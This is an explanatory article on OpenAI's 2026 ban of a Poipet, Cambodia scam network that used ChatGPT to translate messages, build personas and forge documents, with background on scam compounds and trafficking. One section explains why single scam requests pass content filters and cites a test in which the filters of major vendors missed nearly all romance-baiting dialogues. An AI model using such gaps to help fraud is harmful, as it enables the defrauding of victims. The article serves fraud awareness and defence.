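# The Cambodian scam network that OpenAI banned from ChatGPT in 2026

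## What happened, and who was involved?

In 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that scammers in Cambodia were using to defraud people online. Its investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. OpenAI described the case on 31 July in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which dated the bans only to "earlier this year". The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the case on 1 August in *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), and TechRadar followed on 6 August with *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

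The people behind the accounts ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time, and used ChatGPT to write and translate many of their messages to targets. Some users also generated material suggesting that workers in the operation had been trafficked. Based on the scammers' own messages, OpenAI thought the network might have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not determine how much money was lost in total.

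OpenAI said the network "very likely" originated in Cambodia and was "likely" based in or around Poipet, a casino town on the Thai border. It did not name a gang, suspect or building.

### Scam compounds and the people in them

The industry behind the case operates largely from scam compounds, which are guarded sites where many workers, some of them captive, defraud people online for a criminal group. *Compound Crime*, a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), describes operations ranging from a single apartment to entire hotels or walled multi-storey blocks. The bigger sites tend to have a guarded gate, security cameras that face inwards, a dormitory with bunk beds, and an office with rows of computers where people work for twelve hours or more, often at night to suit their targets' time zone. Workers who miss their quotas or try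 to leave are beaten in rooms with blacked-out windows.

The largest compounds are more like small towns. The complex at O'Smach, on the same border as Poipet, covers about 80 hectares, according to *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026), written after a tour that the Thai military gave reporters in April 2026.

The owner of the buildings and the gang running the scams are often separate parties, and several gangs may share one site. Chinese-speaking criminal networks run many of the operations, according to Amerhauser and Thill, often with extra security from local armed groups or police. Japanese and South Korean groups also operate in the region, and most of them appear to rent space from powerful local developers. Reuters' *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* (2026) describes one such landlord,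 a gambling empire controlled by a Cambodian tycoon. The managers also work with recruiters, IT staff, money launderers and officials who sell protection. Some people hold a government post, a business and a criminal interest at the same time, or move between them. Amerhauser and Thill argue that these people shape both the industry and the official response to it.

The workers in Cambodian compounds are mostly foreigners. Some know what the job is when they take it, but many others answer advertisements for ordinary work. Mahtani (2026), in *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions*, interviewed a 24-year-old Ugandan who had accepted a job as a delivery driver at $850 a month and ended up in a compound behind a casino, where his captors made him scam Americans. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) concluded in *A Wicked Problem* (2026) that recruiters had deceived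 most of the workforce about the work or the conditions. Amerhauser and Thill also describe people who arrive by choice and then cannot leave, and people whom traffickers brought in but who stay because they have begun to make money.

Nobody has a firm count of these workers. OHCHR relies on estimates of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries. In 2024, the United States Institute of Peace estimated that there were 500,000 across Southeast Asia. Cambodia's interior ministry has dismissed such figures as exaggerated, though governments in the region have not published full numbers of their own. Counting is difficult partly because police sometimes record possible trafficking cases as visa offences or labour disputes, which leaves those workers out of the victim statistics.

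Counts of compounds are somewhat more reliable. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) reports 86 confirmed compounds in Cambodia as of the end of April 2026, based on survivors' testimony, site visits and satellite images. Researchers counted a site only if they had found both human rights abuses and probable scamming or online gambling there. The figure is a minimum and covers sites active at any time since 2022, some of which have since closed.

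### Why the compounds cluster on borders

Southeast Asia's scam industry grew out of gambling. Chinese-speaking operators moved into the region after China cracked down on casinos at home in the 2000s, and built an online gambling business with its own staff, premises and money-laundering channels. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped travel, the casinos and hotels stood empty. According to Amerhauser and Thill, criminal groups then used these buildings for online fraud, moved gambling workers into the new business and forcibly recruited tens of thousands more. The Jakarta Post's *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (2026) also reports that the industry took off in Cambodia during the pandemic, in closed casinos and apartment blocks in the coastal city of Sihanoukville and in border towns such as Bavet.

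Border towns also attracted scam operations because they lie on trafficking routes, and an operation under pressure from one government can move its staff and equipment into the next country. In many of these towns, the police cannot enforce the law or have reasons not to. In Laukkai, a Myanmar town near China, the army and police left the scam operations alone until an ethnic armed group took the town in 2024. Amerhauser and Thill report allegations that the army and police profited from doing so. In Laos, the best-known site is the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, an area with tax and regulatory privileges for investors. Amerhauser and Thill found no causal link between legal zone status and scamming, although such zones get much of the blame. Many compounds are in "zones" that their developers simply declared.

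According to OHCHR, satellite images and reports from the ground indicate that 74% of known scam compounds are in the Mekong region, which includes Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Compounds also operate in capital cities, usually under the protection of local elites, and raids have pushed some gangs into smaller, less conspicuous premises.

### Poipet before the case

Poipet is in Banteay Meanchey province in north-western Cambodia, across the border from the Thai district of Aranyaprathet. Its main business is casinos, and Future Southeast Asia's *Poipet trip report* says that whenever the town made the news, the story was about gambling crime or scam compounds. *OpenAI*, a report on the bans by the cybersecurity news site The Record, says the city has deep ties to scam operations run by Chinese gangs.

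Poipet was associated with trafficking before the OpenAI case. Human Trafficking Search's *'Hell All Over Again'* describes a 16-year-old Thai boy's journey into the town on a night bus with about two dozen people, all of whom traffickers were selling on to new owners. More recently, AsiaNews (2026), summarising Amnesty's research, reported that Poipet police arrested four Thai victims during a transfer between compounds, held them overnight, and gave them the choice of paying a bribe or calling their employer and going back to work.

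One of the compounds that Amnesty International confirmed lies near the town. In early 2026, managers drove captives there from Chrey Thum, on the far side of the country, because police were heading to the first site. A survivor said a car with military number plates led the convoy. Cambodian authorities investigated the area surrounding the second compound around mid-March.

That investigation was part of a national crackdown that the Cambodian government began in July 2025, promised to complete by April 2026 and then extended. Police carried out raids in Poipet's province again on 6 and 7 April, according to the state news agency AKP's *Cambodia Leaves “No Safe Haven” for Cybercriminals* (2026). On 14 May Thai soldiers caught 16 people walking across the border after a further sweep in the town, according to Khaosod English's *Thai police arrest 16 fleeing Poipet scam compound* (2026).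 Raids were therefore taking place in and around Poipet during the months in which OpenAI must have banned the accounts, but no public evidence connects any of them with this network.

The extent of the crackdown is disputed. The government said more than 250 scam centres had been closed, while Amnesty International found evidence of state intervention at only 24 of the 86 compounds on its list. Amnesty accepts that police probably took action elsewhere that it could not verify.

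### The scams

The scam most closely associated with the compounds is romance-baiting. A scammer builds a fake romance or friendship over days or weeks and then steers the target into a fake investment. The older name, "pig butchering", translates a Chinese phrase that compares the scam to fattening an animal before slaughter. Several workers often handle the same target in turn. A former worker told The Jakarta Post that a "developer" sent the first texts and passed anyone who answered to a "chatter", who spent three or four days finding out whether the person wanted love or money. A "killer" then talked the target through the transfer. A first payment might be about $250, and the total was usually a few thousand dollars. OpenAI found that users in the network it banned were making advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet.

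In an investment scam, which need not involve romance, the target puts money into a fake trading platform or a worthless scheme and sees invented profits on the screen. Mahtani explains that these profits encourage further deposits until one day all the money disappears. The network that OpenAI banned offered supposed investments in cryptocurrencies and spot gold, meaning gold at the current market price for immediate delivery. Some of its users approached targets with dating personas, which made the scheme romance-baiting, and the network also created fictitious investment experts.

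OpenAI's description of the Poipet network includes gambling scams and police-impersonation scams. In a gambling scam, the scammer poses as a representative of an online casino and tells the target about a bonus or a win. The target has to pay a deposit or an activation fee to release the money, which never comes. In a police-impersonation scam, the scammer frightens the target by accusing them of a serious crime and demanding that they pay a fine at once.

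Cambodian groups also run task scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one from an earlier set of accounts, which also seemed to originate in Cambodia. The company had begun investigating those accounts after a tip from Meta. In a task scam, the target gets a highly paid online job, in that case writing fake reviews, and watches the "earnings" add up. To withdraw them, the target must first pay money in, and generally loses both that money and the promised earnings.

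Workers in the same compound can run these schemes side by side, even though the schemes look distinct to a target. The workers message large numbers of strangers and talk to whoever replies, and many follow standard manuals, copies of which have turned up in raids. A gang can therefore switch easily from one story to another. OpenAI said it routinely saw scammers do this, and treated the mixture of schemes in the Poipet network as typical.

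### What OpenAI did

The post of 31 July is a threat report, in which a technology company describes misuse it has found on its own service and the accounts it has banned as a result. OpenAI has issued these reports since February 2024. The first, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (OpenAI, 2024), dealt with government-linked hackers. Later reports also covered scams, covert influence campaigns and surveillance by authoritarian states, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) counted over 40 networks in total by October 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's purpose as helping the industry and the wider public recognise and avoid such threats. A threat report is a company's account of its own investigation, and the people it describes have not had a chance to answer, so it carries less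 weight than a court's finding.

In the Poipet case, OpenAI said it banned the accounts, passed threat signals to other companies and "relevant authorities", and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to come back. Threat signals are details, such as phone numbers, account names or web addresses, that a messaging service or police force can use to recognise the same group elsewhere. The post does not give the number of accounts or name the authorities or their countries. It also does not describe the steps to hinder the scammers' return, which is understandable because a description would help them get around those steps.

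As of early December 2026, there is no known report of an arrest or raid tied to this network. The coverage by IT之家, TechRadar and The Record includes no comment from WhatsApp or the Cambodian government. At the end of August, Cambodia announced the results of its wider action against scam compounds. CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026) reports that more than 3,400 suspects of 29 nationalities were in custody awaiting trial. Some of the people behind the banned accounts could be among them, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI published neither names nor addresses.

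## How did the scammers use ChatGPT on their targets?

Scammers in the Poipet network mostly used ChatGPT to translate and write messages to their targets, and to create the personas they used to send them. They also used it to make images, including forged documents. OpenAI describes the scams in three stages: the ping, in which the scammer makes contact; the zing, in which the scammer stirs up an emotion; and the sting, in which the scammer takes the money.

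A single message can combine the ping and zing stages. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, which defines the stages most fully, gives the example of a text offering a stranger implausible pay for very little work. An accusation from a fake police officer also combines the two, using fear. In romance-baiting, however, weeks can pass between the first message and the first request for money.

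### The ping

The Poipet scammers used ChatGPT to translate and generate conversations on messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. They also used it to create social media posts and to research material for dating profiles.

A fake dating profile needs a job, a history and some interests that will stay believable when the target asks a few questions. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The gang chose that industry because most men would not ask for details about it, and because a woman with her own income would not seem to be after their money.

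Scammers also use the early chat to decide whom to pursue, though to the target it looks like a new acquaintance taking an interest. Another survivor told the researchers that workers had to find out a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept raising doubts.

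ChatGPT mainly helped the scammers with language at this stage. It can translate in both directions, so a worker can hold a conversation in a language they can't read. Jack Stubbs, who leads OpenAI's scam investigations, said in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that "basic translation work" was the most common way scammers misused the company's models. He explained that they translate a victim's message and then get help with the reply. Messages written this way also lack the clumsy grammar that used to give many scams away.

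ChatGPT did not supply the targets' phone numbers or the accounts the scammers used to message them, and OpenAI has not explained how the Poipet network got either. Other gangs in the industry buy them. Gressel and colleagues describe workers registering social media accounts with purchased identities, and profiles that cost $70 to $100 each. OpenAI judged in February that how a scam reaches people plays a significant role in its success, regardless of how much AI the scammers use.

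### The zing

Scammers appeal to different emotions depending on the scam. In the Poipet case, OpenAI found romantic language, promises of guaranteed returns and "risk-free" investments, instructions to keep conversations secret, and urgent appeals to act before fictional bonuses expired.

Romance and promises alone don't stop a target from showing the messages to a sister or a bank clerk, who will probably say they are a scam. A request for secrecy discourages that conversation, and a deadline leaves less time for it. Both tactics work against Stubbs's advice to the public, which is to stop, think and check with a trusted second source. In an earlier case that OpenAI also traced to Cambodia, scammers posing as lawyers had ChatGPT write bogus confidentiality agreements to keep victims from seeking outside help.

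The longer a conversation lasts, the harder it is to keep a persona consistent. Workers have to remember details such as the persona's brother in Singapore and the target's sick dog, and they may be handling dozens of targets or sharing one with other workers. A language model helps because it bases each reply on the text it receives, so a worker can paste in the conversation and a description of the persona and get a reply that fits both. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers in another Cambodian network who had the model write detailed biographies of fake investment experts, then often pasted in what appeared to be targets' messages and asked it to continue in character. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees described a similar copy-and-paste routine, and said they also used ChatGPT to adjust the tone of a draft, for example to make it sound like an upper-class professional.

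The Poipet scammers probably worked in a similar way, since some of them kept up long romantic conversations under fake identities. OpenAI has published some of the network's images but none of its conversations, so it is hard to tell how many of the romantic messages ChatGPT wrote and how many it only translated.

### The sting

In the final stage, the scammers told victims to deposit money to unlock supposed rewards, pay activation fees, or settle fines for crimes they had not committed. They then demanded account information or screenshots of the transfer as proof of payment.

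The stories behind these demands differ, but in each one the target must pay before something good can happen or something bad can stop. The screenshot probably also helps the person typing the messages, who may have no access to the account that receives the money, know when to move on to the next demand.

ChatGPT could write an official-sounding demand for payment, but it did not provide the bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets that received the money, or the means to launder it. People also seem to keep close control of the payment stage. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees consistently said that gangs reserved it for senior specialists, like the "killer" in The Jakarta Post's account, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. The specialists had to improvise, read the target's mood and answer objections. That research covered romance-baiting, though, and a fake fine or a small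 activation fee may not need a specialist.

Targets still had to decide to pay, and many people who receive such messages never do. Some conversations in the Poipet accounts mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those claims.

### The forged images

The network used ChatGPT to generate images of passports, legal notices, stock-purchase confirmations and gambling platform screens. Scammers in the network also made a fake cryptocurrency trading screen and an advertisement for a bogus investment scheme, both of which OpenAI published.

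OpenAI does not explain how the scammers used each picture, but the pictures probably served as false proof for targets who might otherwise have checked the scammers' claims. A passport could persuade a doubtful target that the persona was real. A legal notice could make an accusation look official, and a stock-purchase confirmation could pass for a receipt for money already sent. The gambling and trading screens could show targets a sum that seemed to be theirs.

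A picture of a legal notice does not prove that the notice is real. Recipients can check the notice by contacting the police force or court named on it, using a number they find independently, because a number printed on the notice may connect them to the scammer.

A target who wants to log in and watch the price move needs a working website, not a picture of a trading screen, and gangs have other sources for those sites. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of an investment site, including its source code, cost a little over $200. An image is quicker to make and may be enough for a target who will accept a screenshot of "your account" in a chat window. Scammers could already make such images with editing software before image generators existed, so ChatGPT mostly made the work faster and reduced the skill it required.

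### From a first message to a repeated fee

An invented example shows how the stages fit together. The sums are much smaller than those gangs usually aim for.

Marta, a 58-year-old widow, gets a message on a dating site from "Leon", an engineer working abroad. They move to a private messaging app and write to each other every day for three weeks. Leon asks about her work and her late husband. He never asks for money. One evening he mentions that he has done well trading gold, and a few days later he offers to show her how.

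Marta puts $100 into the platform he recommends. Three days later her balance is $130. She withdraws the $30 as a test, and it arrives in her bank account. Reassured, she adds $400, and within a week the balance has risen to $900. When she tries to take it all out, the platform asks for a $90 activation fee. After she pays, it asks for a $150 "verification deposit", which it promises to return with the rest.

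| Event | Marta pays or receives | Balance on the screen | What she has really lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deposit | pays $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Three days later | nothing | $130 | $100 |
| Test withdrawal | receives $30 | $100 | $70 |
| Second deposit | pays $400 | $500 | $470 |
| A week later | nothing | $900 | $470 |
| Activation fee | pays $90 | $900 | $560 |
| Verification deposit | pays $150 | $1,050 | $710 |

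There was never any gold. The gang chose the numbers on the screen, and the $30 that convinced Marta was part of her own $100. Gressel and colleagues found that real operations often allow such early withdrawals. When the victim later tries to take out a larger sum, the scammers invent fees, account freezes or system errors.

The fees seem reasonable because Marta compares them with the balance on the screen. Paying $90 to release $900 looks worthwhile if she thinks the chance that the platform is genuine is more than one in ten. For the second demand, $150 to release $1,050, the chance must be more than one in seven. So she can strongly suspect a scam and still think the fee is worth paying. The real chance is zero, but she can't see that from the screen, and the gang can make any fee look small by typing in a bigger balance. If she refuses, she also has to accept that the money she has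 already sent is gone, and perhaps that Leon does not exist.

OpenAI published a letter from an earlier Cambodian scam that relied on a similar comparison. In it, the scammers told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah, roughly $1,200, to correct a fictitious data error, and promised a "bonus" of almost twice that amount. (OpenAI's caption converts the payment to $12,000, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes fake jobs that work in much the same way, except that the figure on the screen is supposed to be wages.

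Asking why the platform doesn't take the fee out of the balance exposes most versions of this trick. If Marta really had $900 there, the platform could deduct the $90 and send her $810. A demand for payment before a withdrawal is a strong sign that the balance doesn't exist.

### Why one network ran several scams

Leon's approach started as a romance and turned into an investment pitch, as some of the Poipet scams did. OpenAI attributes such mixtures to opportunism, saying organised groups use whatever story, persona or tactic they think will work.

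Combining the two scams also solves a problem in each. An investment tip is harder to ignore when it comes from someone the target loves than when it comes from a stranger. A romance scammer must eventually ask for money, and a plain request for help with a hospital bill can make the target doubt the relationship. An investment seems to be for the target's benefit, and unlike a hospital bill, it has no natural upper limit. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers introduce the persona's financial expertise gradually and present it as mentoring, so the target hardly notices the change of subject.

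The network's schemes share most of their parts: an invented identity, persuasive text, perhaps a forged document, and somewhere to send the money. The story changes, and ChatGPT makes it easier to write a new one or translate it into another language. Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*, highlighted the passage on blended schemes and called the operation's scope "impressive", which may give the network too much credit because the schemes have so much in common.

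Some of the variety may also come from the way gangs organise their staff. OpenAI described different users running different schemes. According to Gressel and colleagues, scam companies have divisions that each carry out specific scams. A network of accounts that covered several divisions would look very varied, even if each worker told the same story all day. OpenAI has not published a breakdown by account, so either or both explanations could be right.

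### Why a single request can look harmless

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to translate a message telling a woman that the writer misses her and hopes her shift went well. Couples who speak different languages send each other such messages all the time. This one is part of a fraud because the writer is pretending to be someone else, is also writing to thirty other people, and plans to bring up gold next week, but none of that is in the text. A safety filter that examines one request at a time therefore can't detect the fraud, and most people who make the same request shouldn't be blocked.

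Nimmo and colleagues use the term "gray zone" for requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether three filters that Google, Meta and OpenAI offer to software developers could detect romance-baiting scams. They had a language model write 250 week-long dialogues covering only the stages before any money changes hands, and specialists in such scams reviewed a sample. For comparison, they also generated dialogues from other frauds, including fake tax demands. Meta's filter flagged 98% of the tax demands, which were full of threats and urgency, but only 2% of the romance-baiting dialogues, and those were false alarms set off by innocent remarks. The filters from Google and OpenAI, designed mainly to detect abusive language, flagged none of the dialogues of either kind. The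 test did not cover OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT accounts, but it shows that the friendly part of a scam contains little for a filter to detect.

Stricter filters would also make it harder for people to protect themselves. A target who pastes in a suspicious message to ask whether it is a scam may submit the same words as the scammer who wrote it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them.

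The evidence is much clearer when an investigator looks at a whole account. One person may write as a young woman in the morning and a police officer in the afternoon, ask for pictures of trading profits, and translate a series of excuses for charging different people a fee. Nimmo and colleagues say OpenAI looks for such patterns of behaviour instead of judging interactions in isolation. Information from other companies can also help. For example, a messaging service may notice that an account is contacting many strangers, even when each message is polite.

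This explanation works well for translations and small talk, and fairly well for trading screens, which designers mock up every day for real products. It works less well for passports and legal notices. There are far fewer innocent reasons to want a picture of a passport, though a film prop is one, and a filter could flag the request itself. OpenAI has not disclosed whether ChatGPT refused any of the network's requests for forged documents, or how the scammers obtained the ones it produced.

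## What did the chats show about the people doing the scamming?

The Poipet network also used ChatGPT to manage its staff, and some of the chats suggest that workers in the operation were victims of trafficking. OpenAI found users drafting internal announcements, translating messages between colleagues, and keeping notes on recruitment, working conditions and discipline. Many Cambodian compounds have Chinese-speaking managers and workers from elsewhere, so managers may need a translation even to tell a worker about a fine.

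OpenAI saw several signs of trafficking or forced labour. Users made social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, offering recruits a flight, food, housing and the papers to live and work in Cambodia. According to The Record, the advertisements targeted people in India. Users also kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and translated discussions about work permits, visa overstays and recruitment incentives. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts, and possible criminal charges against people whom traffickers had forced to scam.

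### What counts as trafficking

The UN's 2000 trafficking protocol, which Cambodia has joined, defines trafficking by three elements. *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025), Amnesty International's study of Cambodian compounds, summarises them as an action, a means and a purpose. The action is recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person. The means can be force, threats, abduction, fraud, deception, abuse of power or of the person's vulnerability, or a payment to someone who controls them. The purpose is exploitation, which includes forced labour and slavery. All three elements are required unless the victim is a child, in which case the action and purpose are enough.

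Lying about a job to put someone into forced work is therefore trafficking, even if no one is kidnapped. If the trafficker has used any of the listed means, the victim's agreement to the exploitation makes no legal difference.

Forced labour is work that people have not volunteered for and do under threat of a penalty. When the work is a crime, researchers call it forced criminality. Amnesty International uses the separate term because exploiters can also control these workers by threatening to report them to the police.

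Debt bondage means holding a worker through a debt that they must work off. A 1956 UN convention, to which Cambodia is a party, lists it among practices similar to slavery. The term applies when people pledge their own labour against a debt and either the fair value of that labour does not go towards paying it off or the length and nature of the work have no limit. Owing money to an employer does not meet this definition by itself.

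### How strong each sign is

The job advertisements are evidence of recruitment, which is one of the actions in the definition. Whether they were also deceptive depends on what recruits found when they arrived. In the scam trade a "chatter" keeps targets talking, but agencies that run online performers' accounts also hire "chatters", and a jobseeker in India might expect something like customer service. The Record calls the fliers' promises fake, but OpenAI reported only what the promises were, not whether they were kept. Reputable employers of migrant workers often pay for flights and visas, so the offer is not suspicious in itself, but it becomes a trap if the employer later adds the cost to the worker's debt.

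The records of debts and fines could be evidence of the means, because a manager can use a debt to coerce someone, and of the purpose, because they may document forced labour. They could also come from an unpleasant but voluntary workplace, since many lawful employers lend money to staff and recover it from their wages, and some fine people for lateness. Knowing the amounts and whether a worker in debt could resign would help distinguish between these possibilities, but OpenAI published neither.

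Foreign workers who overstay their visas risk arrest if they go to the police. A manager can exploit that fear, or cause the overstay by keeping their passports. Most of the victims interviewed by OHCHR said compound staff had taken their passports, often on the pretext of arranging a visa. But any company with foreign staff has to discuss permits and overstays. The "recruitment incentives" are ambiguous too. They may have been ordinary referral bonuses, or payments to workers for luring their friends into the compound.

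The references to detention and escape are the strongest evidence that workers were held against their will, because people don't need to escape from a job they are free to leave. But "detention" could also mean a police cell or an immigration centre, and OpenAI has not said who wrote these messages. A manager reporting a runaway might use much the same words as a captive planning to run. Mentions of criminal liability could likewise come from a worker frightened of being charged or a manager using it as a threat.

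Together the signs cover all three elements of the definition, and an ordinary business would be unlikely to produce all of them. But the elements must all apply to the same person, and the signs might come from different workers. One might have answered an advertisement, another run up a debt and a third tried to escape. The chats give good grounds for suspecting that the network held trafficked workers, but they don't show that any one worker was trafficked. OpenAI also said it could not determine the circumstances of any particular individual.

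### How a debt can grow while someone works

Suppose Arun, an Indian graduate, takes a "chatter" job in Poipet at $800 a month. When he arrives, his manager tells him he owes $2,000 for the flight, the visa and the recruiter's fee, and that he can leave once he has paid it. The manager puts his wages toward the debt but also charges him for food and a bed, and fines him when he misses his quota.

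| Month | Wage credited | Food and bed | Fines | Other charges | Debt at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | – | – | – | – | $2,000 |
| 1 | $800 | $350 | $250 | none | $1,800 |
| 2 | $800 | $350 | $600 | none | $1,950 |
| 3 | $800 | $350 | $600 | $100 for two painkillers | $2,200 |
| 4 | $800 | $350 | $600 | $300 for a visa overstay | $2,650 |

After four months Arun has earned $3,200 on paper and owes $650 more than when he arrived. Without the fines and extra charges, he could have put $450 a month towards the debt and cleared it in the fifth month. The debt grows whenever the manager adds more than $450 in fines and charges in a month, and the manager sets both the quota and the fines. An honest employer who had lent Arun $2,000 might keep a ledger with the same column headings, so the headings alone prove little.

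The sums in the example are invented, but survivors describe the same method. One Bangladeshi man told OHCHR that his captors made him sign an 18-month contract and set him a profit target of $200,000. A Thai victim had a target of $9,500 a day and could be fined, beaten or sold to a harsher compound for missing it. OHCHR also cites a report of compounds charging $50 for a painkiller. Most of the people it interviewed had received some wages, so being paid does not show that a worker is free. None had received the full salary they were promised.

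Some compounds bill anyone who wants to leave, supposedly for recruitment and living costs. One victim paid more than $3,000, and another was asked for $4,500. Ransom demands to families can be much higher. OHCHR heard of one for $30,000 and cites reports of others as high as $100,000.

### What survivors of Cambodian compounds describe

Between September 2023 and May 2025, Amnesty International interviewed 58 people, nine of them children, who had been inside Cambodian compounds. All had been unlawfully confined, and all but one of their accounts fitted the definition of trafficking. More than a third said they had suffered torture or other ill-treatment. Thirty-two had been sold, had seen others sold or had heard managers threaten to sell them.

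One of the 58, whom Amnesty International calls Lisa, was an 18-year-old from Thailand looking for work during a break from school. Recruiters offered her an office job and sent pictures of a hotel with a swimming pool. Traffickers took her across a river into Cambodia at night. Over the next 11 months, she was moved between seven compounds against her will. After her second escape attempt, three men held her down while a boss beat the soles of her feet with a metal pole.

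The study also describes a compound in Poipet where managers kept people in a room for most of the day and brought them out only to film and photograph their faces, so that the managers could open bank accounts in Thailand. Amnesty International presumes the accounts were for laundering money. These people were part of a scam operation but may never have written to a target.

Bangladeshi returnees interviewed for The Kathmandu Post's *How Bangladeshi jobseekers are trafficked into Cambodia's scam compounds* (2026) described the same pattern of false job offers, confiscated passports and forced scamming behind guarded walls. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025) includes testimony from a forced worker, a Kenyan named Okindo, who said he used the chatbot while posing as a wealthy investor to approach dozens of American estate agents a week. Reuters could not verify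 every detail, but an anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from scam compounds that year.

These interviews can't show what share of scam workers are trafficked, because researchers mostly meet people who got out, often with help from a rescue group, and who were willing to talk. Workers who are happy with the money have little reason to contact Amnesty International. But the practices hinted at in the Poipet chats are well documented in Cambodia, including in these interviews, which makes the darker reading of those chats more plausible.

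### Cambodia's crackdowns

In 2022 the Cambodian government told UN experts that only 19 of the 104 cases it had investigated involved extortion and confinement. It said the others were about labour disputes, debt settlement, "job switches without consent", poor conditions and missing relatives. Some of those may well have been ordinary disputes, but "debt settlement" could also describe debt bondage, and an involuntary job switch could be the sale of a worker to another compound.

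Cambodia's prime minister set up a commission against online scams in February 2025. That May, the national anti-trafficking committee wrote to Amnesty International that the country had taken "drastic measures" with "significant results". It said that from 2024 to early 2025 the authorities had received 3,553 requests to help foreigners and found 3,008 people as a result. They had also carried out crackdowns at 28 locations, sent 19 cases to court and caught 92 ringleaders and accomplices.

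Amnesty International judged this response grossly inadequate. Of the 53 compounds it had identified by June 2025, only two appeared to have closed after the state stepped in. Abuses continued at 20 others after police or soldiers intervened, and 18 seemed never to have been investigated. The researchers couldn't tell whether abuses had stopped at the remaining 13. Lisa was beaten at a compound near Phnom Penh where police had reportedly detained more than 1,000 foreigners a few months earlier.

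The campaign that began in July 2025 was much bigger. Cambodia also took legal action against the Prince Holding Group, a conglomerate that the United States and Britain had sanctioned over scams, and arrested and deported the businessman Chen Zhi. By the end of August 2026 the government counted more than 700 closed compounds, compared with 28 crackdown locations in the earlier period. The two figures measure different things, but enforcement clearly increased. It is less clear how much this helped the workers. OHCHR reported in February 2026 that after raids in the region, operators often resumed or moved their business and quickly found new recruits. Survivors also said that some managers knew about raids in advance and hid or moved workers.

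Amnesty International found that after leaving a compound, survivors typically spent two to three months in police stations or immigration detention, where they slept on the floor and had to pay for food. One survivor told OHCHR that the police who removed him from a compound wanted $100 for transport and another $100 for a phone call. Another survivor said a police translator had told him to write a statement that nobody had abused him.

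### Should forced scammers be punished?

Under the non-punishment principle, states should not punish trafficked people for offences they committed as a direct consequence of being trafficked. The principle covers immigration and labour offences as well as crimes such as fraud. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) set it out in guidelines in 2002, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Cambodia belongs, included it in its 2015 anti-trafficking convention. In a June 2025 guideline, ASEAN told members to apply it even to serious crimes and gave cyber-scamming as an example.

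The principle is fairer to the workers and also weakens managers' hold over them. Compound operators tell captives that they will face criminal charges if they leave, and the threat works because it is often true. Groups in Thailand told OHCHR that they had helped 34 people arrested after leaving scam centres, some of whom spent years in detention. A court in Chiang Rai cleared eight of them in July 2025. Most anti-trafficking laws in the region do not explicitly recognise forced criminality. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) quotes the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, calling for such laws to do so.

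The people who lost their savings also have a claim to justice, and any arrested scammer can say that he was forced. Someone therefore has to separate forced workers from willing ones, but many don't clearly belong to either group. Some workers knew that the job was fraud but not that they would be locked in. OHCHR regards people whom scam operators deceived, coerced or threatened into crime as trafficked, so a worker who knew about the fraud can still count as trafficked. One Bangladeshi victim said his captors had ordered him to beat other workers. A harder case would be a man who was tricked into a compound, began to earn commission and then turned down a real chance to leave. It is doubtful that his later frauds were a direct consequence of the trafficking.

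Careful interviews might settle some of these cases, but survivors and local groups told Amnesty International that police rarely asked survivors about their experiences in detail. Amnesty's interviews did not focus on the scamming, partly because questions about it might have made survivors more afraid of prosecution. As a result, even the best research covers how willingly people scammed in less detail than how their captors treated them.

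The chats also don't reliably show which scammers were captives. A captive with a quota to meet has good reason to write a charming message, and it will look the same as one from a colleague working for commission. OpenAI may therefore be banning either one when it bans an account for fraud.

### What a company can do for the workers

Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not the local government does. OpenAI would find it hard to help individual workers, because it may know an account's email address and rough location but not who is typing or which room they are in. It can still keep evidence, such as a ledger showing that a worker's debt rose every month. That could support the worker's claim to be a victim, perhaps years later in a court like the one in Chiang Rai. OpenAI has not said whether it kept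 the Poipet records for that purpose.

Giving the police a worker's name could alert the people holding that worker. Amnesty International found that in many police "rescues", officers never entered the compound. They met a boss or guard at the gate, who handed over the person who had asked for help. The anti-trafficking committee itself said that police often searched for people with the cooperation of the premises' owner. A Vietnamese woman told OHCHR that after she tried to get her sister out, the sister was beaten, tasered and locked up without food for seven days.

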